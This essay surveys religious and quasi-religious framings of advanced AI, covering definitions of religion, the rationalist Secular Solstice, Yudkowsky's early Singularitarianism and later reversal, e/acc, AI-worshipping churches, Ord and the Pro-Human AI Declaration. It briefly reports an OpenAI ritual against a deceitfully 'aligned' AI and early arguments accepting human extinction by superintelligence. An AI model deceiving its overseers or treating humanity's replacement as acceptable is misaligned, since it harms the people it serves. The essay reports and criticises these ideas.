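# Religious and quasi-religious framings of advanced AI as a source of shared meaning and purpose

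## What counts as a religious framing of AI

Some people who expect artificial intelligence to transform or end human life use religious language to talk about it. They describe building it as a calling, or resisting it as a duty of all humanity. A few have written rituals for facing the danger, and a few have founded new religions. Clergy from established religions have joined the discussion, and critics have called the whole subject a doomsday cult.

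Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at virtually every mental task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The worry connecting these terms is that if companies build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, humans will share the planet with something more capable than they are, whose aims may not take humans into account.

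By late 2026 that worry had spread well beyond specialists. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30, found that 38% of US adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. In May, for *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) also put two opposed statements about purpose to US adults. Some 64% agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks, and 36% agreed that it would free people to find more of both. The two figures add up to 100, so the 64% probably includes people who only leaned that way. Inside the industry, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that the laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct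 and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

Most of the discussion comes from five groups. The rationalist community grew from the mid-2000s around the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and its members care about clearer reasoning and, very often, about AI risk. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and AI risk is among its main causes. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want companies to build AI as fast as possible and believe that doing so furthers the universe's own direction. The pro-human coalition asks people of opposed politics and creeds to act together on what they have in common as human beings. The churches and other established religions apply much older teachings about what a person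 is to AI. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* singles out Pope Leo XIV and his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*.

### Two kinds of definition

Whether a framing of AI counts as religious depends on the definition of religion, which scholars have never agreed on. Roughly, some define religion by what people believe and others by what it does for them.

The first kind of definition, called substantive, defines religion by belief in a distinctive kind of reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* places three well-known definitions in this group. In 1871, the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as "belief in spiritual beings". That excludes forms of Buddhism that have no gods, so later writers used broader definitions. In 1902, William James described religion as the belief that there is an "unseen order" and that our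 supreme good lies in adjusting ourselves to it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz required ideas about "a general order of existence", which can include karma and the Dao.

A functional definition drops that requirement. For the theologian Paul Tillich, religion is whatever dominant concern organises a person's values. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), defines it as a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things, "things set apart and forbidden", which unites its followers in a single moral community. Durkheim called that community a Church, by which he meant a group whose members picture the sacred in the same way and turn that picture into the same practices, rather than a building or a priesthood.

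Durkheim included community in this definition to exclude magic. Magicians also have spirits, ceremonies and prayers, so the part about the sacred fits them about as well as it fits priests. But Durkheim wrote that the magician has "a clientele, not a Church", because his clients come to him much as a sick man comes to a doctor and may never meet one another.

People now ask chatbots why they suffer and what gives their lives meaning. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026), an essay by a religion scholar, treats this as a possible beginning of a new kind of religious movement, but grants that AI has no creed, congregation or membership. In Durkheim's terms, its users are a clientele rather than a Church. The 73% of Americans who worry about human survival are not a Church either, because they share an opinion but no rites.

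A group whose rites call on no god is harder to classify. The Secular Solstice, a rationalist winter holiday, is one example. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes how nearly 500 people gathered for it in a Berkeley theatre in December 2025 and sang together in the face of possible extinction by AI.

The group does not meet Tylor's definition of religion, because its beliefs involve no spirits. A Boston organiser, commenting on the LessWrong post *General thoughts on Secular Solstice*, summarises the message of one frequently used reading as "Humanity does not have plot armor". Plot armor is the protection a story's hero enjoys because the author still needs him. Denying that humanity has it is a claim about the overall shape of reality, which might have interested Geertz, but the claim is that nothing behind the visible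 world looks after us. James's definition fits even less well, because the later songs of the evening call for defiance of an indifferent universe, and nobody can defy an order while seeking harmony with it. The group therefore fails the substantive test, or is at best a borderline case.

Durkheim's test gives a different result, though not a clear-cut one. The lack of a god doesn't rule out a religion, since Durkheim considered Buddhism both a religion and atheistic, a judgement that the essay *Why Durkheim really thought that Buddhism was a 'religion'* sets out to explain. The moral community is easy to find, since people travel from Europe for the event and many work on AI safety for a living. It is harder to identify anything sacred in Durkheim's sense of "set apart and forbidden". One of the event's producers told Religion News Service that it feels sacred "in a way", which is a much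 weaker claim. Humanity's future is the most obvious candidate, but rationalists estimate the probability of losing it and argue about the numbers in public, which people do not usually do with something taboo.

Whether the singers count as a religion depends on how much of Durkheim's definition one keeps. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Definition Of Religion* notes that scholars often find both a substantive and a functional element in it. Someone who requires only a moral community will count the singers as a religion, but someone who also requires the sacred may hesitate. Tillich's definition applies to each person separately. A researcher who has arranged a career, a home and most friendships around preventing extinction clearly has a dominant concern, while a guest who came for the music does not.

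The drawback of functional definitions is that they are so broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars have used them to class nationalism, capitalism, Marxism and celebrity fandom as religions. Edward Bailey, who developed the idea of "implicit religion", lent credence to the popular opinion that "everybody has a religion of some sort". If everybody does, then having a religion doesn't distinguish people who fear AI from anyone else.

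### Quasi-religion, meaning-making and millenarianism

For most purposes, the term "quasi-religious framing" is enough. Such a framing presents a secular matter using forms of religion, such as calling, salvation, ritual or prophecy, without requiring belief in the supernatural. A writer can use the term to describe songs and sermons without first deciding whether the people involved belong to a religion.

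Sociologists use the noun "quasi-religion" a little differently. According to Robbins, in *Quasi-Religions*, Arthur Greil developed it for groups that deal with the sacred but don't fit easily with what Americans ordinarily call religion, such as Alcoholics Anonymous. Greil and Robbins later drew a finer distinction, according to the reference entry *para-religion*. Quasi-religions make supernatural claims, as astrology does, while "para-religions" express an ultimate concern without making such claims. The Berkeley singers would be para-religious. Tact is another argument for such hybrid words. Heidelberg University's *Formations analogous to Religion* recommends "religion-analogous" partly because the plain word "religion" provokes defensive and even aggressive reactions.

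The term "framing" also comes from sociology. Frames are shared schemas that people use to interpret events and decide how to act. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied frames in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and in interviews with 57 AI professionals. They found that people use frames to cope with practical difficulties, such as keeping up with the news or deciding who is responsible for harm, and that people with rival frames disagree over whether to slow AI development or speed it up. Their framework is general, and religious framings are one kind among many.

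Frames help people make meaning, that is, to fit events, especially frightening ones, into a story about what matters and what to do. Religion is a very old way of doing this, and the sociologist Talcott Parsons defined religious ideas as answers to problems of meaning. But people can also make meaning without ritual or doctrine, as a doctor does when deciding during an epidemic that this is what all the training was for.

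Millenarianism is the narrower belief that the present world will soon end in a total upheaval, often followed by a perfected one. The historian Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, calls it trite by now to point out that talk of superintelligence resembles this pattern. People who expect an aligned superintelligence to answer every question and end every quarrel fit the pattern more closely than people who expect extinction, who foresee the upheaval but no perfected world. Moynihan considers this difference fundamental because an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction leaves a universe without morality.

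### Who is speaking

What a religious label implies depends on who applies it. Critics often use one to accuse accelerationists, or the people who want to restrain them, of having a faith they will not admit to, usually implying irrational zeal. Moynihan points out that opponents of climate science and of "woke" politics make the same charge, so its popularity is poor evidence that it fits AI in particular. Outsiders' labels are not always hostile. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) called Lighthaven, the Berkeley complex where rationalists meet, "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence". That is a reporter's description, and the people who meet there may or may not see themselves that way.

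Members also describe themselves in religious terms, with varying seriousness. Raymond Arnold, who created the Solstice and helps run LessWrong, has earnestly described his role as that of a "village priest". A less serious example is the running joke at Bay Area parties that AI researchers are "building God". Avital Balwit writes in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026) that none of Balwit's acquaintances mean it literally. As chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Balwit knows the parties well but also has some reason to make the joke sound harmless. Self-descriptions are good evidence of how people see themselves, or would like others to see them, but weaker evidence of what they are.

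Some people set out to build something that works as religion does. Arnold, a former Catholic, designed the Solstice in 2011 because he wanted a tradition to match his new worldview. Such an event resembles a church service by design, so pointing out the resemblance exposes nothing. A critic can still object that the event works badly or too well.

The same few hundred rationalists can be the target of the accusation, the source of the joke and the designers of the ritual, and some of them resent this. The overlap makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Arnold's "village priest" shows that one influential member finds the religious comparison useful, but not that his neighbours hold their views about AI on faith.

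### Accuracy, benefit and truth

Arguments about these framings also tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the framing describes a group accurately, whether it benefits the group's members, and whether its underlying beliefs are true.

Whether a group is accurately called religious depends on the definition chosen and on what the group believes and does. A functional definition cannot show whether the group benefits its members, which requires evidence about the members themselves. Rites can bind people into a moral community without being good for them, for example when a group holds its members so closely that they stop seeing anyone outside it.

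Whether Coxon and Hubinger are right depends on how capable AI systems become and whether anyone can align them, not on the existence of a choir in Berkeley. Functional definitions of religion have the advantage of avoiding the question of whether beliefs are true, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Durkheim himself declared that "there are no religions that are false", a line that Datta and Milbrandt (2014), in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life*, connect with his view that religion has a real foundation in social life. So showing that worry about AI functions as a religion is no evidence about whether the worry is correct, a point critics often miss. Showing that the worry meets a substantive definition of religion could be such evidence. For example, if people believed in the danger because a prophet had received it in a vision, that would be a fair reason to discount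 the belief.

The questions are related in one way. People who have built friendships, careers and a yearly holiday around a prediction may find it painful to give up, even when the evidence turns against it. That is a good reason to have outsiders check their arguments, though the outsiders would still need to examine those arguments before rejecting them.

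## Building superintelligence as a sacred purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky now argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. In the 1990s, he thought building it was the only purpose in life he could defend. He explained his reasons in unusual detail and later attacked them just as thoroughly.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls coming across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, when he was about seventeen, and knowing at once that creating one would be his life's work. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had named this event the "singularity", comparing the creation of minds greater than our own to a point where the old ways of predicting the future break down. Yudkowsky and his friends called the minds beyond it "Powers".

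### The Interim Meaning of Life

In December 1996, a sceptic on a mailing list asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure of his views. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: Singularity-worship* with a theory of goals. One goal often serves another, as when a man crosses the room to get a tissue so that his nose will stop itching. Most such chains, he argued, end in a goal that evolution or upbringing instilled and nobody has justified. The meaning of life, if there is one, would be a goal that justifies itself. Yudkowsky could not work out what it was, so he adopted an "Interim Meaning", which was to "Find the Meaning via Singularity". He reasoned that a Power (a superintelligence) would question all its goals and so would also search for the meaning of life, with a much better chance of finding it.

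Two months later, Yudkowsky in turn accused his opponents of being religious. Some of them held that people can give life whatever meaning they like. In *The Religion of Arbitrary Value* (1997), he called this belief circular, because anyone who gave it up would have no reason to return to it, and he thought unreflective faith in God had the same defect. He said he could argue for the Interim Meaning to someone who didn't already believe in it.

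The argument also had a version in terms of expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed it from memory. Suppose that life has meaning with probability p, and that if it has none, every outcome is worth zero. Then:

value of building = p × (value of building if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

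If nothing matters, building a superintelligence and not building one both have zero value, so that possibility doesn't affect the choice, however likely it is. By this argument, we can act as if life has a meaning, and since philosophers have failed to find it, we should build something that can. Anyone who objected that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity then faced a dilemma. Either wiping out humanity was right, or nothing was right or wrong and the objection had no force.

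By 2000 this purpose had a name, Singularitarianism, and a written code. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and works to do it. It graded activity at 25% for helping when a chance came up, 50% for looking for chances and 80% for creating them. Singularitarians also had to accept for themselves whatever fate they expected for the rest of humanity, which excluded anyone who wanted godhood only for themselves. Yudkowsky published a plan the same day, and his announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), gave 2010 as the target date.

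In return he held out the hope of "Apotheosis", meaning endless growth in mind and character for every human being, though he said he could not promise it. The work already gave him freedom from guilt. About 150,000 people died every day, he wrote, and he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye because he was trying to put a permanent stop to all of it. He called this "a nice feeling", and it is easy to see why a young person would want it.

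Yudkowsky denied that Singularitarianism was religious. He described the singularity as a natural event that people would bring about by pressing buttons, and said Singularitarians were "not sitting in a circle chanting over a computer". People with mystical motives could join if they mentioned those motives no more than once. But in October 2000, a member of a related mailing list wrote that she found the older Extropian principles easy to remember and to chant. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, told her that they seemed to care about the same qualities and asked what she thought of his own principles.

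The purpose was also compatible with human extinction. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking us apart for spare atoms. He accepted the possibility. He wrote that humanity would die out some day anyway, and asked whether it was so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater". The Principles named this outcome the "Shiva-Singularity" and suggested that all of humanity might still share it as a goal. The signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration presumably would not, since they reject the replacement of humanity. Yudkowsky also wrote in 1998 that his dedication barely changed as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0% and 90%. He thought this let him weigh the evidence calmly, but it also meant that almost no evidence about the danger could have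 changed what he did.

Yudkowsky also saw no reason to go slowly. Tim Freeman, a correspondent, had objected in November 1996 that people should aim for the route most likely to reach the singularity, since any suffering during a delay was small compared with the loss from never getting there. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Interim purpose* that the fastest route was the most likely to succeed, because civilisation might not last. The Principles argued that sooner or later somebody would make either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. The leading candidate for the superweapon was nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, which he expected to cause a short global war.

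### Why Yudkowsky turned against it

The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that wiping out humanity is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had overlooked this because he thought of "should" as a force that would move any mind that understood it. But if engineers could build a superintelligence that worked out the right action and then took it, they could also build one that knew just as much about morality, worked out the right action in exactly the same way, and then did something else.

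The expected-value calculation doesn't help. Yudkowsky later pointed out that it would give the same result if every outcome were worth 100 instead of zero, because a case in which all outcomes are equally good doesn't affect which choice is best. The calculation therefore leaves out the case in which nothing matters, but it still includes the one people fear, in which things do matter and the machine doesn't care about them.

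Yudkowsky claimed early on that an AI with no goals could reason its way to some. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Real meaning of life has been found* pointed out another gap in this argument, asking why an AI with no goals would bother to carry out the reasoning. If the AI already had a goal, the commenter argued, learning that another goal was easier to score well on would give it no motive to switch.

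Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby) dates the process to roughly 2000 to 2003. In the 2001 revision of the Principles, he already admitted that things had "gotten a bit more complicated" since he began working on Friendly AI, his early name for what most people now call alignment. In *Re: The Quest for the Purpose of Life* (January 2002), he still recommended his old guide to the meaning of life, but called it "a bit obsolete". He made the full break later. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he had gone six years without properly updating his plans and finally had to stop and say, "I'm not ready."

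This also changed his view of speed. In 1996 he had treated an interim answer as good enough to act on, but in 2008 he wrote that nobody should build a superintelligence on "an interim understanding", however good the excuse for hurrying. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, disagreed in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected safety to take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, so a group that insisted on safety first would probably finish second and have little effect on the future. Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan will lead to a good outcome. Legg could have been right about which group would finish first without giving anyone a reason to want to be that group.

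The old view still has at least one adherent. *Real meaning of life has been found* looks for others who accept the early argument and says that Yudkowsky abandoned it because of "irrational beliefs". In *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*, another LessWrong thread, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky dismisses anything he wrote before about 2003 as the work of "me as a kid". His reversal is some evidence against seeing the field as a faith, because he found and published the error himself. People who see it as one could fairly answer that this took him years, and that he went on believing superintelligence was the most important thing in the world.

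### Cosmism, effective accelerationism and OpenAI

Yudkowsky printed the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's praise at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, his first long treatment of the problem, but Goertzel stayed hopeful and never came to share the alarm. Goertzel set out his own philosophy, cosmism, in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* quotes his forecast that humans will "merge with technology" and that this will fulfil "most of the promises of religions". He means this literally, and his manifesto includes the eventual resurrection of the dead by scientific means. Cosmists value growth, joy and choice above all, and they are supposed to help mind spread through the universe. Their creed is gentler than the Shiva-Singularity because it expects people to take part in what comes next.

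Effective accelerationists (e/acc) are less attached to people. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the movement, has described it as a "meta-religion". Its reasoning starts from thermodynamics. Living things and civilisations capture energy to maintain and copy themselves, and those that do this best tend to spread. Verdon concludes that the universe favours ever more capable intelligence. Followers therefore want to protect the process of growth, whether humans or machines carry it on. An early e/acc website, quoted by Religion News Service, declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Followers are expected to build quickly and resist regulation, and they look forward to a civilisation that fills the galaxies.

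It is unclear how many accelerationists believe all of this. The investor Marc Andreessen is among the best known, but the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Someone who thinks that may oppose regulation for ordinary commercial reasons. Critics who use the acronym TESCREAL treat cosmism, singularitarianism and several related movements as a single secular religion. But in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to these critics in Asterisk, Brennan says it is natural for atheists to seek purpose in improving this world.

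Some of this language has reached AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, and has suggested that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". Altman's prediction resembles an earlier claim about human purpose in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, where Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that our role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

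The journalist Karen Hao describes rituals at OpenAI in *Empire of AI* (2025). At a company retreat, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that had seemed good and aligned but turned out to be deceitful. He told his colleagues that OpenAI had a duty to destroy such an AI. He also led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities). The chant fits the picture of engineers worshipping what they build, but the fire fits it less well, because the participants were rehearsing the destruction of their own product. Neither event shows what most of the staff believed, since people can join in such rituals without believing in them.

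### Worshipping AI and becoming gods

Anthony Levandowski, a former Google and Uber engineer, founded a church for AI called Way of the Future. Its stated aim, made public in 2017, was to worship a godhead based on artificial intelligence. Levandowski hoped the church would also ease the handover of the planet to whatever was coming. *Anden i maskinen* (2026), an article by Daniel Alm in the Swedish magazine Fokus, quotes Levandowski's promise that this time worshippers would be able to really talk with God "and know that it's listening". Alm sees this as a shift from belief towards response, in which a god who answers at once replaces a silent one.

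Chatbots now answer their users, and will do so in a religious voice if asked. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) analysed two long conversations with Claude 3 Opus, which played Maitreya, the future Buddha, in one of them. They traced its imagery to scriptures, the writings of new religious movements, science fiction and the posts of small online communities. A worshipper who consults such a system will therefore hear, among other things, what earlier worshippers have written. They also noted that a chatbot of that period did no computation between a user's messages, so it was not listening during that time.

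Way of the Future never attracted much of a congregation. Levandowski had closed it by early 2021, and when he announced its revival in 2023, he said a couple of thousand people were interested, though he is the only source for that figure. Alm names two other new movements that worship AI as a god. Theta Noir is an artists' collective that awaits a benevolent superintelligence. The Church of Molt came out of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in early 2026, so most of its members would be programs. It is unclear how many people belong to either. These groups attract reporters because they are the only ones that straightforwardly say they worship a machine, but they are poor evidence about the far larger number of people who build AI or fear it.

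Lincoln Cannon, who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006, wants people to become gods. Mormons already teach that humans can become like God, a process theologians call theosis. In his March 2026 essay *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion*, Cannon argues that people can become like God only as whole communities, and that most readers of the teaching have missed this, its most important part. He complains that transhumanists imagine enhancement as a private upgrade and Mormons imagine exaltation as a personal reward. He thinks both views lead to selfishness, which at superintelligent scale he considers the "ultimate extinction risk".

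Cannon thinks the main danger is that machine intelligence will diverge from human interests, so he recommends integrating the two as closely as cooperation and compassion allow. This requires a shared purpose, which he thinks religion is good at creating. He calls religion "the most powerful social technology" and says that the opportunity to use it in this way is passing. Of these proposals, his depends most on how people relate to one another, and it is the only one from an established religious tradition.

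Cannon's argument is weaker on the machines. Centuries of experience suggest that shared worship can lead people to care about the same things, but it works through their bodies, families and need for company, which a machine may not have. Cannon does not explain why integration would draw a machine's aims towards ours rather than ours towards the machine's. If engineers could ensure the first, they would already have solved most of the alignment problem, and if they can't, closer integration could make the danger worse.

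### From a tendency to a duty

Several of these movements share a story in which matter gave rise to life, life to minds, and minds to machines that will carry intelligence across the cosmos. The magazine Maisonneuve (2010) retold it with some irony, ending with humanity's heirs "waking all of creation from its long slumber". People who tell this story often conclude that we ought to speed up the process.

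The conclusion does not follow, because a premise about what the universe tends to do doesn't imply anything about what people ought to do. The universe has other tendencies that nobody feels bound to assist. Yudkowsky himself observed in the Principles that the universe will eventually become unliveable if nobody intervenes, and he thought that should be prevented. The tendency of intelligence to spread is also less certain than the story suggests. If it regularly spread between the stars, we might expect to see signs of it, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no outcome for an intelligent species that was consistent with such empty skies.

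In the 1990s Yudkowsky replied to the logical point that an "ought" can come only from another "ought". He reasoned that, by the same logic, a cause can come only from another cause and a real thing only from another real thing, so one could prove that nothing exists. Since things do exist, he concluded that the logic must fail somewhere and that a superintelligence might find out where. But even if he was right that an "ought" can come from something else, he had not found out how, so his argument doesn't help someone who wants to know what to do now.

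Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* takes up Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be a "bootloader" for digital superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's main software. It suggests that Musk might have accidentally answered the question of life's meaning, arguing that many of the most meaningful human pursuits have brought about strange and slightly horrifying futures that turned out wonderful, and that people have always identified with the next generation. Parents do love children who will outlive them and disagree with them, but superintelligence might kill the people who built it, which parents don't usually fear from their children. A bootloader also has nothing left to do once the main software is running, which makes it an odd model for the purpose of human life.

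A better accelerationist reply is that standing still is more dangerous. Religion News Service reports that Verdon and others regard a failure to accelerate as the real existential threat, and the young Yudkowsky similarly framed the choice as one between a superweapon and a superintelligence. This argument supplies the missing "ought", because nearly everyone agrees that humanity should survive. But it also makes the cosmic story unnecessary, because whether building quickly is safer than building slowly depends on how likely the other disasters are and whether anyone can align the machine, not on the direction of the universe.

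The best argument in these texts starts from human ignorance. Yudkowsky wrote in the Principles that nearly everyone he could look back on, including his past selves, had been wrong about fundamental questions because they lacked arguments that somebody discovered later. He expected at least as many remained to be found. If so, our present ideas about what matters are probably wrong in ways we can't yet see, and a wiser mind would be worth having. This is a good reason to want one eventually, but also a reason to avoid irreversible steps. People who may be badly wrong about what matters should be slow to risk everything on a machine that might not share even what they have got right.

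## Calls for humanity to unite against the danger

The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, also starts from how little we know about what matters but draws the more cautious conclusion. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then take as long as it needs to decide what to do with its future. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) calls safeguarding that future "the defining challenge of our time". He asks everyone, rather than a few engineers, to think as members of one species.

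### The perspective of humanity

Ord proposes asking what humanity should do, whereas moral philosophers usually ask what one person should do and occasionally what a nation should do. He counts the 10,000 generations before us and however many come after as part of humanity. In a 2019 talk in London, he gave five reasons to protect humanity. A catastrophe would kill the people then alive, prevent a future that might be immensely long, and betray the ancestors who built what we have. Risking one also shows a collective lack of prudence, and Earth may hold the only intelligent life in the universe.

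His estimate of the danger is a short multiplication. From the fossil record he puts the natural risk of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. He judges the risk from existing human causes, such as nuclear weapons, to be about 30 times larger, and the risk from emerging ones, chiefly engineered pandemics and AI, about 50 times larger again:

1/10,000 × 30 × 50 = 0.15, or roughly one in six

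If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten more centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. So Ord thinks this period must be short, because humanity will either reduce the risk or not survive. He told his audience that coming through it would be "the meaning of our time", and that schoolchildren would one day study it. This offers listeners a sense of purpose very directly, by giving them a role in responding to a frightening risk.

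People's role in these calls is fairly undemanding. The young Yudkowsky graded people by how much they did for the singularity, but when someone asked Ord whether everybody should now give only to long-term causes, he said no. The proceeds of his book go to protecting the long-term future, but he donates from his own income to global health.

Ord's outlook might seem familiar to a religious reader, because monotheists expect God to care in roughly the same way, equally for everyone who has lived or will live. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a secular version of this outlook "the point of view of the universe". Monotheists also expect God to know already what is good for everyone, whereas in Ord's account humanity would have to stop and find out.

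A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found Ord's case for caring about the distant future incomplete. Ord also says that humanity's future is almost entirely within humanity's control, but in practice humanity has only the kind of control that drivers have over a traffic jam. No single driver can end the jam, and no institution exists that could adopt a "grand strategy" for humanity.

### Russell and Einstein

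On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC broadcast on nuclear war, "Man's Peril", which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes as the most celebrated of his broadcasts. He reworked its warning into *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which is still published by Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that grew out of it. Eleven people signed, including Albert Einstein, who died before it appeared. They wrote as "members of the species Man" and asked readers to set aside, if they could, their feelings about communism. If people could remember their humanity and "forget the rest", the way lay open to "a new Paradise", and if not, they risked "universal death". This prospect of paradise or destruction is close to the millenarian pattern, except that the signers left the outcome to human choice.

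The eleven signers also admitted that their appeal was weakened because the word "mankind" "feels vague and abstract", and people hardly imagine that the danger is to their own children. A shared identity helped the signers agree on the danger, but they began to differ over the remedy, and two added reservations in footnotes. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, wanted to renounce war only as a means of settling differences "between States", which would presumably still allow revolutions. The geneticist Hermann Muller wanted any reduction in arms to be balanced.

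The historian Jason Dawsey, in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, admires Russell's appeal to a "species consciousness" but finds that it gives readers little guidance on what they should do. The closing resolution asks scientists and the public to urge governments to settle disputes peacefully, but it gives ordinary people almost nothing concrete to do.

### Changing consciousness first

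Some writers think people must change inwardly before they can act as one. The founder of an organisation called Flourish makes this case in an EA Forum post, *How shifting feedback loops towards soulful ways of being is essential*. The founder argues that a misaligned "Moloch AI", made up of corporations, governments, universities and social norms, already rules us and will produce a misaligned digital version whatever safety researchers do. The founder's remedy is a collective move to "Soul Metaphysics", in which people treat love, nature and the spirit world as the goal that everything else serves. Developers who lived this way would notice what human flourishing requires and would supposedly build it into their machines.

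The founder thinks this could happen in five to ten years, which many people who fear AI would consider too slow. It depends on new habits in areas as varied as food, grief and childbirth, and on groups that offer belonging and trust. Flourish first tried an online marketplace and membership, but gave them up because the work needed people in the same place. Its main constraint is now funding.

The trouble with digital shortcuts is believable and would not have surprised Durkheim. The alignment claim is much weaker, because a developer can sincerely love the natural world and still not know how to make a system share that love. Cannon's argument for communion with machines has the same gap. The theory is also insulated from criticism, because it attributes people's failure to engage with it to the Moloch AI's "immune systems", which turns a sceptic's doubts into further evidence for the theory.

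The futurist Jamie Metzl suggests that AI itself could help unite people. In *Can AI Foster a Global Consciousness?* (June 2024), he argued that technology has always shaped religion, as the printing press helped Protestantism, and that it could now help people add a sense of common responsibility to their existing identities. He imagines an algorithm that studies all of humanity's recorded traditions and writes a manifesto from the best of them, which might one day have the standing of the Talmud. He has since written a book, *The AI Ten Commandments*, with GPT-5.

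His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and whose surprising play taught human players new ideas. He muddles the example, because Lee played the "God move" in the fourth game, not AlphaGo. A larger problem is that Go has a score, so players could check AlphaGo's ideas by winning with them, but people who disagree about how to live have no similar way to check a manifesto. They might accept one because they trusted its author, and many people who fear AI would consider that trust part of the danger.

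### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The largest attempt to organise people around a common humanity came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014. In January 2026 its co-founder Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry because one of its directors, Emilia Javorsky, had noticed that corporate views tend to take over such meetings. At least 94% of those present approved each principle put to them.

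FLI published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. It contains 33 principles under five themes.

| Theme | Some of its demands |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Off-switches for powerful systems; no superintelligence without broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies or bailouts; democratic support for major changes to work and society |
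| Protecting the human experience | No emotional exploitation of children; safety tests for chatbots; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases |

The names at the top of the declaration's website are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The site lists 904 more people and 313 organisations, though a few names appear twice. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, evangelical and interfaith bodies with their own reasons for supporting the declaration, and some very small businesses.

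FLI asked signatories to agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, and some added their own comments. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour body, stated that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. The Project Liberty Institute noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration.

The label "pro-human" implies that someone is against humans, and the preamble identifies the opponents. It describes companies in a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions, and an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity itself. This fringe exists, as the early e/acc website with "no affinity for biological humans" shows. The press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, who calls the movement an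 "immune response", a metaphor that casts the companies as an infection.

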